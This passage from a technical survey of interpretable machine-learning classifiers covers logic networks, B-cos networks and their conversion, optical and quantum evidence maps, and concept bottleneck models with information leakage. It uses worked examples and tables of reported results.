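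The third assumption is that the rules for a given case are independent. The paper concedes that this is "false in most cases", and gives the example of a heavy green ball and a bouncy green ball, which both depend on the same unrecorded colour. Suppose that an object is a heavy, bouncy ball and that half of all such balls are green. Each rule then has a probability of 0.5. The two rules are either both true or both false, so the probability that at least one is true is also 0.5. The formula instead gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, because it counts the possibility of green twice, much as the classifier built from counts of congressional votes gave extra weight to one group of 16 members.

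Without the assumption, the network would need too many calculations to be usable in practice. The assumption does no harm when all inputs are yes-or-no facts and no relevant information is missing, but then the outputs are always 0 or 1, and the network is a set of logical rules with no probabilities to explain. The assumption fails in many of the cases where a probability between 0 and 1 would be useful.

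### Short rules and their accuracy

Perreault and colleagues compared their network with XGBoost and with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which learns similar rules but adds them up in an ordinary linear layer. They report F1 scores and numbers of rules, both averaged over five splits of the data. An F1 score combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right.

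| Dataset | Logic network, F1 | Rules | RRL, F1 | Rules | XGBoost, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 8.0 | 100 | 313.6 | 99.9 |
| Chess endgame | 99.3 | 9.2 | 99.5 | 461.8 | 99.3 |
| Monk's second problem | 79.2 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 101.0 | 87.9 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 6.8 | 98.9 | 35.0 | 99.0 |
| Wine | 94.4 | 29.4 | 95.6 | 38.6 | 98.2 |
| Income | 65.4 | 69.2 | 80.3 | 2,855.2 | 70.5 |
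| Balance scale | 57.5 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 691.6 | 66.9 |

On tic-tac-toe, where the task is to tell from the final board whether X has won, the logic network found exactly the eight winning lines. RRL was just as accurate, but it used more than 300 rules and missed a quarter of the winning lines. Monk's second problem is an artificial puzzle with 15 true rules. The logic network recovered about half of them and RRL recovered none, but RRL's predictions were much better. A rule-based model can therefore predict well without containing the rules that generated the data.

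The logic network did badly where no short set of rules exists. For example, a balance scale tips to the side with the larger product of weight and distance. This is easy to understand, but expressing it with AND and OR means listing all 625 possible cases. Training is also difficult because gradients shrink as they pass through long products. RRL's lead of almost ten points over XGBoost on the income data is surprising, and could be partly due to a difference in how the F1 scores were calculated.

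The rules can also vary from one training run to the next. In an early test on tic-tac-toe, one network learned that X wins if a diagonal contains no O, instead of learning that X wins if a diagonal contains three X's. Both versions classify every final board correctly, but a reader would get a different account of the game from each.

For the kidney data, Perreault and colleagues merged the networks from the five splits, pruned the result, and found four rules that correctly classify all 400 patients. They warn that this does not prove the rules right, since the sample is small and they used all of it to choose the rules. One rule is that a patient with diabetes has chronic kidney disease. Every patient with diabetes in the sample has the disease, so the observed frequency is 100%. Because the rule is so short, a doctor would see at once that this figure reflects how the 400 patients were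 chosen and is not a new patient's risk, since many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys.

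## Networks that give an exact map of the evidence for each class

Classification by components has a readable last layer, but the deep version still uses a black-box backbone. B-cos networks change every layer, so that for any one picture, a class's logit reduces to a single sum over the pixels. A person can then see how much each pixel raised or lowered the logit. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) introduced the design, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended it to newer kinds of image network.

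### The B-cos transformation

An ordinary unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a classification head does. This sum equals the length of the weight list, times the length of the input list, times the cosine of the angle between them:

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine measures how closely the weights and inputs align. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An ordinary unit can therefore produce a large output because its weights match the input well or because the weights are large.

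The B-cos transformation rescales the weights to length 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|^B × (sign of the cosine)

With B = 1 this is an ordinary unit whose weights have length 1. A larger B shrinks the output of poorly aligned units. Suppose two units receive the inputs 3 and 4, which form a vector of length 5.

| Unit | Weights | Cosine | Output, B = 1 | Output, B = 2 | Output, B = 3 |
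|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 1 and 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.08 |

If these were ordinary units, doubling Q's weights would raise its output to 6, above P's. In a B-cos network, a unit's output cannot exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when its weights align perfectly with the input. Böhle and colleagues argue that training for high logits on the correct class therefore pushes the weights in every layer towards patterns typical of that class.

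### One matrix for each picture

Once the picture is fixed, each cosine is just a number. With B = 2, unit Q computes 0.6 × (1 × 3 + 0 × 4), as an ordinary unit with weights of 0.6 and 0 would. Each layer therefore multiplies its inputs by a matrix, which is a table with one row of weights per unit. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers together gives a single matrix for the whole network:

logits = W(x) x

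The matrix is written W(x) because it depends on the picture, x. Its row for "cardinal" has one weight for every input number. Multiplying each weight by its input gives a map of contributions that add up exactly to the logit for "cardinal".

In the example with B = 2, suppose the outputs of P and Q, 5 and 1.8, feed a class unit with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 5.08 and the cosine is 0.956, so the logit is 4.86. The class unit's effective weights are its original weights times 0.956, which gives 0.765 for P and 0.574 for Q. Multiplying these by the first layer's effective weights gives a weight of 0.803 for the first input and 0.612 for the second. The inputs contribute 3 × 0.803 = 2.41 and 4 × 0.612 = 2.45, which add up to the logit of 4.86.

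For photographs, each pixel supplies six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of them. Without the extra three, a black pixel would consist of zeros and could never contribute. The map shows the sum of the six contributions at each pixel.

The sum is exact only if the layers add no constants, because a constant contributes to the logit without coming from any pixel. Böhle and colleagues therefore remove the constants from ordinary layers and from the normalisation layers that rescale features to keep training stable. In vision transformers, they keep one kind of constant, the learned numbers that encode each patch's position. A map over the image alone is then incomplete, but they found that this did not make the maps harder to interpret.

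An input's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. If the first input in the example drops from 3 to 0, the logit falls from 4.86 to 1.64. This drop of 3.22 is larger than the input's contribution of 2.41 because the cosines also change. The map divides up the logit for this picture but does not predict the logit for an altered one.

### An exact sum is not enough

Many ordinary image networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given picture, this is the same as multiplying each number by 1 or 0. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that a ReLU network without constants therefore also reduces to one matrix per picture, with contributions that add up exactly. The exact sum is not special to the networks in this section, since the head of an ordinary network has one too.

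Alignment is supposed to make the matrix readable to people. A class's row of weights generally means little to a person in ordinary networks, but in a B-cos network it tends to look like the object itself when displayed as colours.

Böhle and colleagues isolated this effect by training a nine-layer network with different values of B on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each unit passed on the larger of two transformations, so the network could learn complex patterns even at B = 1. At that setting, the network had an exact map but no extra pressure towards alignment, as in the objection. As B rose, the maps looked more like the objects and scored significantly better in a test of localisation. Accuracy rose from 93.5% at B = 1 to a peak of 93.8% at B = 1.25, then fell to 93.2% at B = 2 and 92.4% at B = 2.5. The sum was exact at every setting, so the improvement in the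 maps must have come from alignment.

It is less certain why alignment works. The original argument relies on weights of length 1, which limit each unit's output. But Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification* that a normalisation layer after a B-cos layer cancels any change in the size of the weights. They stopped rescaling the weights and still got good maps, which suggests that the cosine factor matters more than the limit on the output.

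### The grid pointing game

The localisation test, called the grid pointing game, uses photographs that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence. Researchers arrange nine of them, each of a different class, in a three-by-three grid, which the network processes as a single picture. For each class, the score is the share of the map's positive contributions that falls on the photograph of that class. A map that spread its contributions evenly would score 11%.

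Böhle and colleagues used 500 such grids. The B-cos networks' own maps scored close to the maximum and higher than every post-hoc method the team tried on those networks. Post-hoc methods applied to ordinary networks also scored lower. For vision transformers, the team used grids of four photographs and moved the network across the grid in steps, because these networks relate all parts of a picture to one another and artificial grids easily disrupt them.

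In Arya and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, a small image network, the ordinary version's matrix scored 21.4% and the B-cos version's scored 87.4%. The two versions differed in alignment and also in constants, which only the ordinary one has. When they converted the ordinary network to a B-cos network with B = 2 but kept the constants, its matrix scored 47.2%. Without the constants, the matrix scored 87.6% and the network's accuracy was about the same.

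The game tests whether a map highlights the right photograph among nine, which is much easier than highlighting the decisive part of a bird. A map that highlighted the branch behind a cardinal would score as well as one that highlighted its beak. The game also uses photographs that the network classifies easily, so the scores may not hold for pictures it gets wrong, where people most need an explanation.

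### From the logit to the probability

Böhle and colleagues convert each logit with a sigmoid of its own:

probability of class c = sigmoid(logit of c / T + log(1/(C − 1)))

With C classes, a logit of zero gives a probability of 1/C, which is 0.001 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If the fixed scale T is 1, a probability of 0.90 requires a logit of 9.1.

Each class's probability depends only on that class's logit, so one map is enough to account for it. This avoids the problem that additive models have under a softmax, where interactions between classes make their curves misleading. However, the probabilities need not sum to 1. On ImageNet, Böhle and colleagues found that networks with normalisation layers tended to rely on evidence against the wrong classes. They therefore trained these networks to give each wrong class a probability of 1/C, where C is the number of classes, instead of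 0. A probability of 1/C corresponds to a logit of zero. A network that met this target perfectly would give the right class 1 and each of the other 999 classes 0.001, for a total of 1.999.

### What the map leaves out

A map may show that a cardinal's head contributed most to the "cardinal" logit, but not whether the crest, the beak or the colour was responsible. Displaying the weights in colour gives a hint, but the reader has to identify the feature.

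Subtracting one class's map from another's shows which parts of the picture count more towards one class than the other, and the differences add up exactly to the gap between the two logits. Böhle and colleagues did this for pictures the network was unsure about and found areas that supported each of the two leading classes. This comparison addresses Rudin's complaint about heat maps that look the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

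The map also treats the scaling factors as fixed. The cosines, the normalisation and a transformer's attention weights all depend on the picture, but the map does not show what determined them. A patch could change the logit by altering these factors, even if its own contribution on the map is small.

Because every unit in a B-cos network has its own exact map, researchers can also inspect units in the middle of the network. In one layer of DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found units that respond to wheels, faces and eyes, whatever their colour, size or pose. Several others respond to watermarks, which can help a network predict the class if only some classes' pictures have them. The researchers chose these labels themselves after looking through 100 pictures for each unit.

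Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025) try to show what the network recognised by pointing to training pictures. Their method, *COMiX*, uses a B-cos network as its backbone. It finds the training picture with the most similar features and takes its label as a first guess. It then selects the features most informative about that class, finds the training pictures with the closest value for each feature, and picks the class by a majority vote of their labels. The B-cos maps show which regions of the new picture and the training pictures produced each feature. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that the explanation determines the prediction, but only when every vote agrees with the first guess. Two regions can also produce the same value without looking alike to a person, as happened with ProtoPNet's matches. Since the method chooses by vote, it gives no class probability to explain.

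### Accuracy and the cost of conversion

Böhle and colleagues first built B-cos versions of four standard networks and trained them from scratch on ImageNet. The B-cos VGG-11 was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary version, while DenseNet-121, ResNet-34 and Inception were 1.1, 1.6 and 1.9 points less accurate. Training DenseNet-121 for twice as long closed its gap. The B-cos versions took up to 60% more time to train and run. Böhle and colleagues later reported more than 80% accuracy for their strongest models, some of which they trained for 600 passes through the data instead of the usual 90.

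Training from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Arya and colleagues convert networks that others have already trained. Much of the conversion leaves the outputs unchanged. For example, the original network takes three colour values per pixel, whereas the converted one takes six. After the usual normalisation, 1 minus the red value becomes the negative of the red value. If the original weight for red is w, weights of w/2 and −w/2 on the two versions therefore give the same result. Arya and colleagues also keep the network's ReLUs. The network's computation changes only when they remove the constants and set B to 2. They then train it further so that its weights can adapt.

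The table gives some of their results on ImageNet. "ViT" stands for vision transformer. The last column shows how much less training the converted network needed to match the B-cos network trained from scratch.

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Training speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 3.1 times |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 2.0 times |
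| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 9.0 times |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 5.0 times |
| ViT, tiny | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 9.0 times |
| ViT, base | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 1.6 times |
| ViT, large, with convolutional first layers | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | none |

Across all 12 networks, accuracy averaged 2.5 points higher with conversion than with training from scratch. Ten of the converted networks matched the accuracy of training from scratch, and did so 5.2 times faster on average. The other two never matched it. The speed-up does not count the training of the original network. Five converted networks also beat their originals, though conversion gave them extra training that the originals did not get. The two ResNet-50 rows suggest that this extra training matters. The newer weights come from longer training with more varied pictures, and converting that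 stronger network lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points.

Arya and colleagues also converted a version of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The converted model can show which parts of a picture make it similar to a phrase such as "a photo of a cow". It classified pictures less accurately than the original CLIP but more accurately than an alternative that attached a B-cos network to CLIP through a single trained layer.

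### Graphs and language

The same method works on data other than pictures, provided every step still reduces to a matrix. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) applies it to graph neural networks, which classify things made of connected parts, such as molecules made of atoms. In each layer, the network combines every atom's features with those of its neighbours. If it does this by addition and otherwise uses only B-cos transformations, a single matrix gives each atom's contributions to a class's logit.

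Groß and colleagues tested the contributions on three collections where they knew which nodes determine the class. In one, the class depends on which two halogen atoms a benzene ring carries and where they sit, so the correct nodes are the ring and the two halogen atoms. They took as many of the highest-scoring nodes as there were correct nodes and measured the overlap between the two sets, which is 1 if the sets are identical. The comparison included two post-hoc methods and GSAT, another graph network designed to be interpretable.

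| Dataset | Ordinary network, F1 | B-cos, F1 | Overlap, B-cos | Overlap, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Benzene rings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Digits as graphs | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Activity against lung cancer | 0.80 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Activity against HIV | 0.79 | 0.73 | – | – |
| Patterns in artificial networks | 0.69 | 0.69 | – | – |

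Elsewhere in the paper, the ordinary network scores about 0.90 on the digits, so the B-cos network's advantage there may be closer to three points than seven. The B-cos network lost accuracy only on the two datasets from real chemical screening. Nobody knows which atoms matter in those molecules, so the tests cannot show whether users would get better explanations in exchange for the lower accuracy. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that overlap with the expected nodes measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, while faithfulness in their network follows from the exact sum.

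Like B-cosification, *B-cos LM* (2025) converts pretrained models, in this case language models. Groß and colleagues cite it as evidence that B-cos networks can be competitive on text, and that interpretability somewhat reduces accuracy there too.

### Splitting the probability itself

The contributions in a B-cos map add up to a logit, which a sigmoid then turns into a probability. *Seeing Why* (Tongloy and Jomtarak, 2026) describes classifiers built from light or quantum circuits in which the contributions add up to a measured probability.

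These classifiers encode a picture as a list of positive and negative numbers called amplitudes, whose squares sum to 1. Lenses or quantum gates mix the amplitudes linearly, so every output is a weighted sum of them. Only the final measurement is non-linear, because it squares the outputs. In the optical version, a camera records the light in 128 regions, with 12 or 13 assigned to each of ten classes. The measured probability of a class is the fraction of the arriving light that falls in its regions. A picture that carried no information would give each class a probability of about a tenth. Tongloy and Jomtarak explain how far a class's probability is above or below that level.

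Suppose there are two amplitudes, 0.8 and 0.6, and two classes. The first class's output is (0.8 + 0.6)/√2 and the second's is (0.8 − 0.6)/√2. Their squares are 0.98 and 0.02. Multiplying out the first square gives

0.98 = 0.8²/2 + 0.6²/2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32 + 0.18 + 0.48

The first two terms add up to 0.50, the probability the class would have without any information. The remaining 0.48 comes from the product of the two amplitudes. Splitting it equally gives each amplitude a contribution of 0.24, so the contributions add up exactly to the amount by which the class's probability exceeds 0.50.

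The same approach works for thousands of amplitudes. Squaring a weighted sum produces only squares of single amplitudes and products of pairs, so no term has to be divided among three or more amplitudes. A ReLU or a cosine factor before the measurement would break this pattern. Tongloy and Jomtarak call the pictures Born evidence maps, after the rule in quantum mechanics that turns amplitudes into probabilities. They point out that the mathematics is not new. When the amount of arriving light is held fixed, the values in the maps equal the Shapley values, which take far more work to calculate for most models.

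In practice, the displayed maps leave out part of the exact sum. The encoding subtracts the picture's average colours, so that dark details count as much as bright ones, and stores the averages separately. The averages belong to no pixel, so the maps don't show their contribution. In the optical model, this missing part was larger than the total in 26% of the test pictures.

The probability that the classifier reports also differs from the measured one. The measured probabilities vary too little between classes to train the system well, so a fixed formula ending in a softmax exaggerates the differences. If one of ten classes receives 15% of the light and the others share the rest equally, the formula gives that class a probability of about 0.99. The map explains why the class received 15% instead of 10%, but does not divide the 0.99 into contributions. In this respect the design falls short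 of ProtoTree and classification by components, whose contributions add up to the final output.

### Tests of the evidence maps and their cost

Tongloy and Jomtarak tested the maps on 300 colour photographs from ten classes, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. In the simulated optical classifier, replacing the 5% of pixels with the most evidence for the true class by the picture's average colour lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 8.7%. Replacing random pixels lowered it only to 70.6%. Removing the pixels with the most evidence against the true class raised accuracy to 97.3%. Two existing methods ranked the pixels about as well as the new maps did, so the maps' advantage is their exact sum rather than a better ranking.

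The maps also revealed a flaw in the data. In one quantum model, most of the evidence for "leopard" lay along the border, because the leopard photographs had a dark frame. Blanking the border lowered the model's accuracy on leopards to 10%. When Tongloy and Jomtarak trimmed the photographs and retrained, the evidence moved to the animals' bodies and legs. But they had noticed the frame in test pictures, so they describe all their results on the trimmed photographs as exploratory.

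The quantum version can measure how much each part of a picture contributes to the result. It classifies the whole picture, that part alone and the rest alone, then combines the three results. On an IBM quantum chip, maps of 30 randomly chosen pictures, each divided into four blocks, had a correlation of 0.82 with the exact values. The correlation was 0.88 for a variant in which the third classification used the whole picture with the signs of the rest reversed, instead of the rest alone. The chip classified only 37.7% of the 300 photographs correctly, compared with 56.3% for an exact simulation of the same model, mainly because loading a picture onto the chip distorts it. The optical version exists only in simulation.

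Accuracy is much lower than that of an ordinary network, as the results on the same photographs show.

| Classifier | Trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum circuit, simulated | 1,460 | 54.9% |
| Logistic regression on the pixels | 30,730 | 59.7% |
| Optical classifier, simulated | 5,124 | 72.3% |
| Unrestricted linear mixing, then squaring | 1,048,576 | 75.7% |
| Small convolutional network | 25,578 | 85.4% |

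The optical classifier made nearly twice as many errors as a small convolutional network, a basic kind of image network. The model with unrestricted mixing drops the physical constraints of lenses and plates but stays linear up to the measurement, and it gains only about three points. So most of the gap probably comes from the linearity that makes the exact split possible, though Tongloy and Jomtarak caution that this one model doesn't set a limit on what such classifiers could achieve.

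## Concept bottleneck models, which pass every prediction through named properties

An exact evidence map can show that a bird's head raised the logit for "cardinal", but not which feature of the head was responsible. In a concept bottleneck model, the backbone scores a fixed list of named concepts, such as "crest" or "black wings", and a classification head computes the class probabilities from these scores. The layer of concept scores is called a bottleneck because the head receives no other information about the image.

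The idea predates deep learning. In 2009, researchers were recognising faces and animals from named attributes, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea with a simple method. It resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty when a unit's output differs from its concept label. Only the training pictures need these labels.

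### A bird with three concepts

The invented example below has three concepts. The photograph shows a cardinal, but a leaf hides part of its crest, so the backbone gives "crest" a score of only 0.2. Each entry is the class's weight for a concept times that concept's score.

| Concept | Score | Cardinal | Tanager | Finch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 0.2 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 |
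| Black wings | 0.4 | −1 × 0.4 = −0.4 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | −1 × 0.4 = −0.4 |
| Streaked breast | 0.1 | −1 × 0.1 = −0.1 | −1 × 0.1 = −0.1 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Logit | | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Probability | | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The model wrongly gives the tanager the highest probability. A birdwatcher who looks at the table can see that the crest score is too low and change it to 1. Each logit then changes by 0.8 times the class's weight for "crest". The cardinal's logit changes by +3.2, the tanager's by −1.6 and the finch's by −0.8. The new logits are 3.5, −0.9 and −1.0, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

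Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. Interventions are the main practical advantage of the design, because a person may find it easier to see whether a bird has a crest than to name its species. An ordinary network has no number for "crest" that a person could change.

Adding the same number to all three crest weights would not change any probability, as in any additive model with a softmax, so the sign of a single weight can still be misleading.

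### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the backbone and the head:

- *Independent training* teaches the backbone to predict the concepts and the head to predict the class from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- *Sequential training* teaches the backbone first, then trains the head on the backbone's predicted scores, so the head can adapt to its mistakes.
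- *Joint training* adjusts both parts at once to reduce a combined penalty:

loss = class loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

A small λ shifts the emphasis from getting the concepts right to getting the class right. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network.

They tested the three versions on two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs. In the other, it classified birds into the 200 species of CUB using 112 concepts. The knee column shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of how far the predicted grade typically is from the true one.

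| Model | Knee error | Birds misclassified | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues trained separate linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the concepts from its features. The probes made nearly three times as many errors as the bottleneck models, so it helps to build the concepts in from the start.

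On knees, the bottleneck cost no accuracy. The sequential model even matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which all relationships are linear and the noise is random. As the training data grow, the ratio of the independent model's excess error to the ordinary model's is at most

((k/d) × class noise + concept noise) / (class noise + concept noise)

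where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and the noise terms are variances. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, a class noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.10. A few cleanly labelled concepts can therefore make learning easier.

On birds, joint training was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the other two methods were 6.5 and 6.8 points less accurate. Because the original concept labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote, which affects much of the later research. If most crow photographs were labelled as showing black wings, all of them received that label, even those in which the wings weren't visible. To predict such a label correctly, the backbone may have to identify the species first and infer the wing colour from it. The concept scores would then be accurate,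 but the explanation would wrongly present the species as inferred from the wing colour.

### What happens when people correct concepts

To simulate an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related concepts as a group, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups before accuracy improved much. They corrected the groups in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. The simulated expert also never made mistakes, whereas a real one would.

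With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model did best, although it was not the most accurate model before correction. Its head had learned from true concept labels, while the heads of the other two models had learned from predicted scores, which are distributed differently. A joint model trained on the knee data with a λ of only 0.01 got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected, because its head relied on concept scores that had drifted from the true concepts.

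The choice between logits and probabilities as concept scores involved a similar trade-off. In the bird models trained sequentially or jointly, the head receives concept logits, not probabilities as in the example above. Certainty would correspond to an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its training logits if it was present and to the 5th if it was absent. A joint model whose head received probabilities was easier to correct, but it misclassified 22.4% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used logits.

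Correcting a property's score shows how the model's prediction changes, not what would happen if the property itself changed. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that grades arthritis partly by swelling. Raising the swelling score raises the predicted grade, but causing swelling in a patient's knee would not cause arthritis.

Concepts can also make a model less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, using one type of place for each species in training, and then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training.

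### Scores that carry more than their names

The head's arithmetic is exact, but the explanation is correct only if the "crest" score measures a crest and nothing else. Researchers call it leakage when a concept score also carries other information that helps predict the class.

Suppose a model has only one concept, "crest", and has to tell apart three equally common species. Its backbone gives every cardinal a score of 0.95, every tanager 0.10 and every finch 0.02. Only cardinals have crests, so with a threshold of 0.5 the concept prediction is correct for every bird. But the head can also use the difference between 0.10 and 0.02 to separate tanagers from finches. The model then classifies all three species perfectly, and its explanation wrongly attributes the distinction between tanagers and finches to the presence of a crest.

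Joint training encourages this leakage, because the class loss rewards any useful information in the scores. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that leakage also occurs without joint training. In one of its examples, a model tells even digits from odd ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Perfect yes-or-no answers would identify the 4s and 5s, which make up a fifth of the digits. The rest are evenly split between even and odd, so a head that used only those answers would be right 60% of the time. The soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, contained much more information. A detector for 4s also gives different scores to a 9 and a 0, because a 9 looks more like a 4.

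Even concepts unrelated to the task leaked enough information for good performance, and leakage increased with the number of random concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains this geometrically. Computing concept scores projects the data onto a few directions, and the projection preserves some of the data's structure whatever the directions are called. Leakage can occur even with an empty concept, because the detector's scores still vary from picture to picture and the head can use that variation.

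### How researchers measure leakage

The simplest measure is how much better a head does with soft scores than with hard ones, which are rounded to 0 or 1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) expresses the difference as information:

leakage = H(class | hard concepts) − H(class | soft and hard concepts)

H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, in bits. In the example with one concept, the hard answer identifies the cardinals, but the other two-thirds of the birds are equally likely to be either of two species. This leaves an average of 0.67 bits of uncertainty. The soft scores remove all of it, so the leakage is 0.67 bits.

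*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's score contains more information about the class than the concept's true label does. In inter-concept leakage, the score contains more information about other concepts than the true label does, as when a "beard" score partly reflects baldness.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measure leakage across the whole bottleneck. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. They then train a pair of simple classifiers on the first concept, another pair on the first two, and so on. In each pair, one classifier receives the true labels and the other receives the model's scores. If the scores predict the class better than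 the true labels do, information must have leaked into the scores. The researchers average the gaps in performance, counting a gap as zero when the true labels predict better, and divide by the largest possible average.

With three concepts, the true labels might give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model's scores might give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.17. Dividing this by the largest possible average, 0.33, gives a leakage of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

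By this measure, an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on human labels had a leakage of 0.41 when it predicted the sex of celebrities from 39 facial features, with "big lips" and "bald" leaking the most. On birds the leakage was only 0.10, but that is weak evidence that little information leaks. If every bird of a species has the same concept labels, the true labels nearly identify the species, so the model's scores have little room to improve on them. The measure can also miss information that a linear classifier cannot extract.

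### What the repairs cost

The most direct fix is to pass only hard concepts, rounded to 0 or 1, to the head. This stops the head from using small differences between scores, but it also discards genuine uncertainty. In the example with three concepts, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 all round to 0, so every logit is 0 and each bird gets a probability of one third. These probabilities no longer reflect that black wings were fairly likely and a streaked breast was not.

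Koh and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost. Their independent model, whose head was trained on hard labels but received soft predictions in use, misclassified 4.1 percentage points more birds than the joint model. Some of this gap probably comes from the loss of leakage, and some from the mismatch between the head's inputs in training and in use. The joint model's slightly better concept predictions may also have contributed.

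A milder repair is to restrict the head, as Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) do in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*. They give each class a list of zeros and ones marking which concepts it should have. For each class, the model adds up the differences between the picture's concept scores and the list, then chooses the class with the smallest total. If a cardinal should have only a crest, a tanager only black wings and a finch only a streaked breast, the totals in the example are 1.3, 0.9 and 1.5, so the model chooses the tanager. Correcting the crest score changes the totals to 0.5, 1.7 and 2.3, so it chooses the cardinal.

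Each concept's share of the total is easy to read, and there are no arbitrary weights. Leakage should also do less harm, because the difference between crest scores of 0.10 and 0.02 can change a total by only 0.08, whereas an ordinary head could multiply that difference by a large weight. The drawbacks are that every concept counts equally and the output is a distance instead of a class probability.

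Side channels instead let information bypass the concepts openly, so that less of it needs to be encoded in the concept scores. Koh and colleagues suggested a direct connection from the picture to the class for cases where the list of concepts is incomplete. They also warned that a person can set "crest" to 0 while the direct connection still responds to the crest. *V2C-CBM* (2025) describes two later versions. PCBM-h adds a residual whose meaning is unclear, and Res-CBM tries to translate that residual into further concepts.

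A model may need information beyond the named concepts to predict accurately. If two species have identical concept labels, a model without leakage or a side channel can only guess between them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that restricting the head to the bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy in such cases. Debole and colleagues add that leakage has made some models respond better to interventions, so it is not clear that it should always be avoided. But accuracy gained through leakage or a side channel doesn't come from the named concepts, so an explanation that lists only those concepts omits part of the reason for the prediction.

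### Concepts from other models

Few datasets have human labels for every concept, so newer models get both the concepts and their labels from other AI systems. A language model proposes descriptions that should help recognise each class. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text as lists of numbers in the same space, then scores how well each description fits each picture. The same idea extends to text. For instance, the language model Steerling-8B splits each token's score into concepts.

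Three versions appear in many comparisons. LF-CBM, the first to use concepts written by GPT-3 and to scale to ImageNet, trains a backbone to reproduce CLIP's scores. LaBo passes CLIP's scores directly to the head. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, to detect whether and where each concept appears, and trains a backbone on the results.

Debole and colleagues compared machine labels with human labels. On birds, 97% of Grounding DINO's detections were correct on average, and it found 90% of the concepts that were present. CLIP's figures were 53% and 58%. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, they were only 32% and 30%, even though colours and shapes are easy concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that such pictures differ too much from CLIP's training data.

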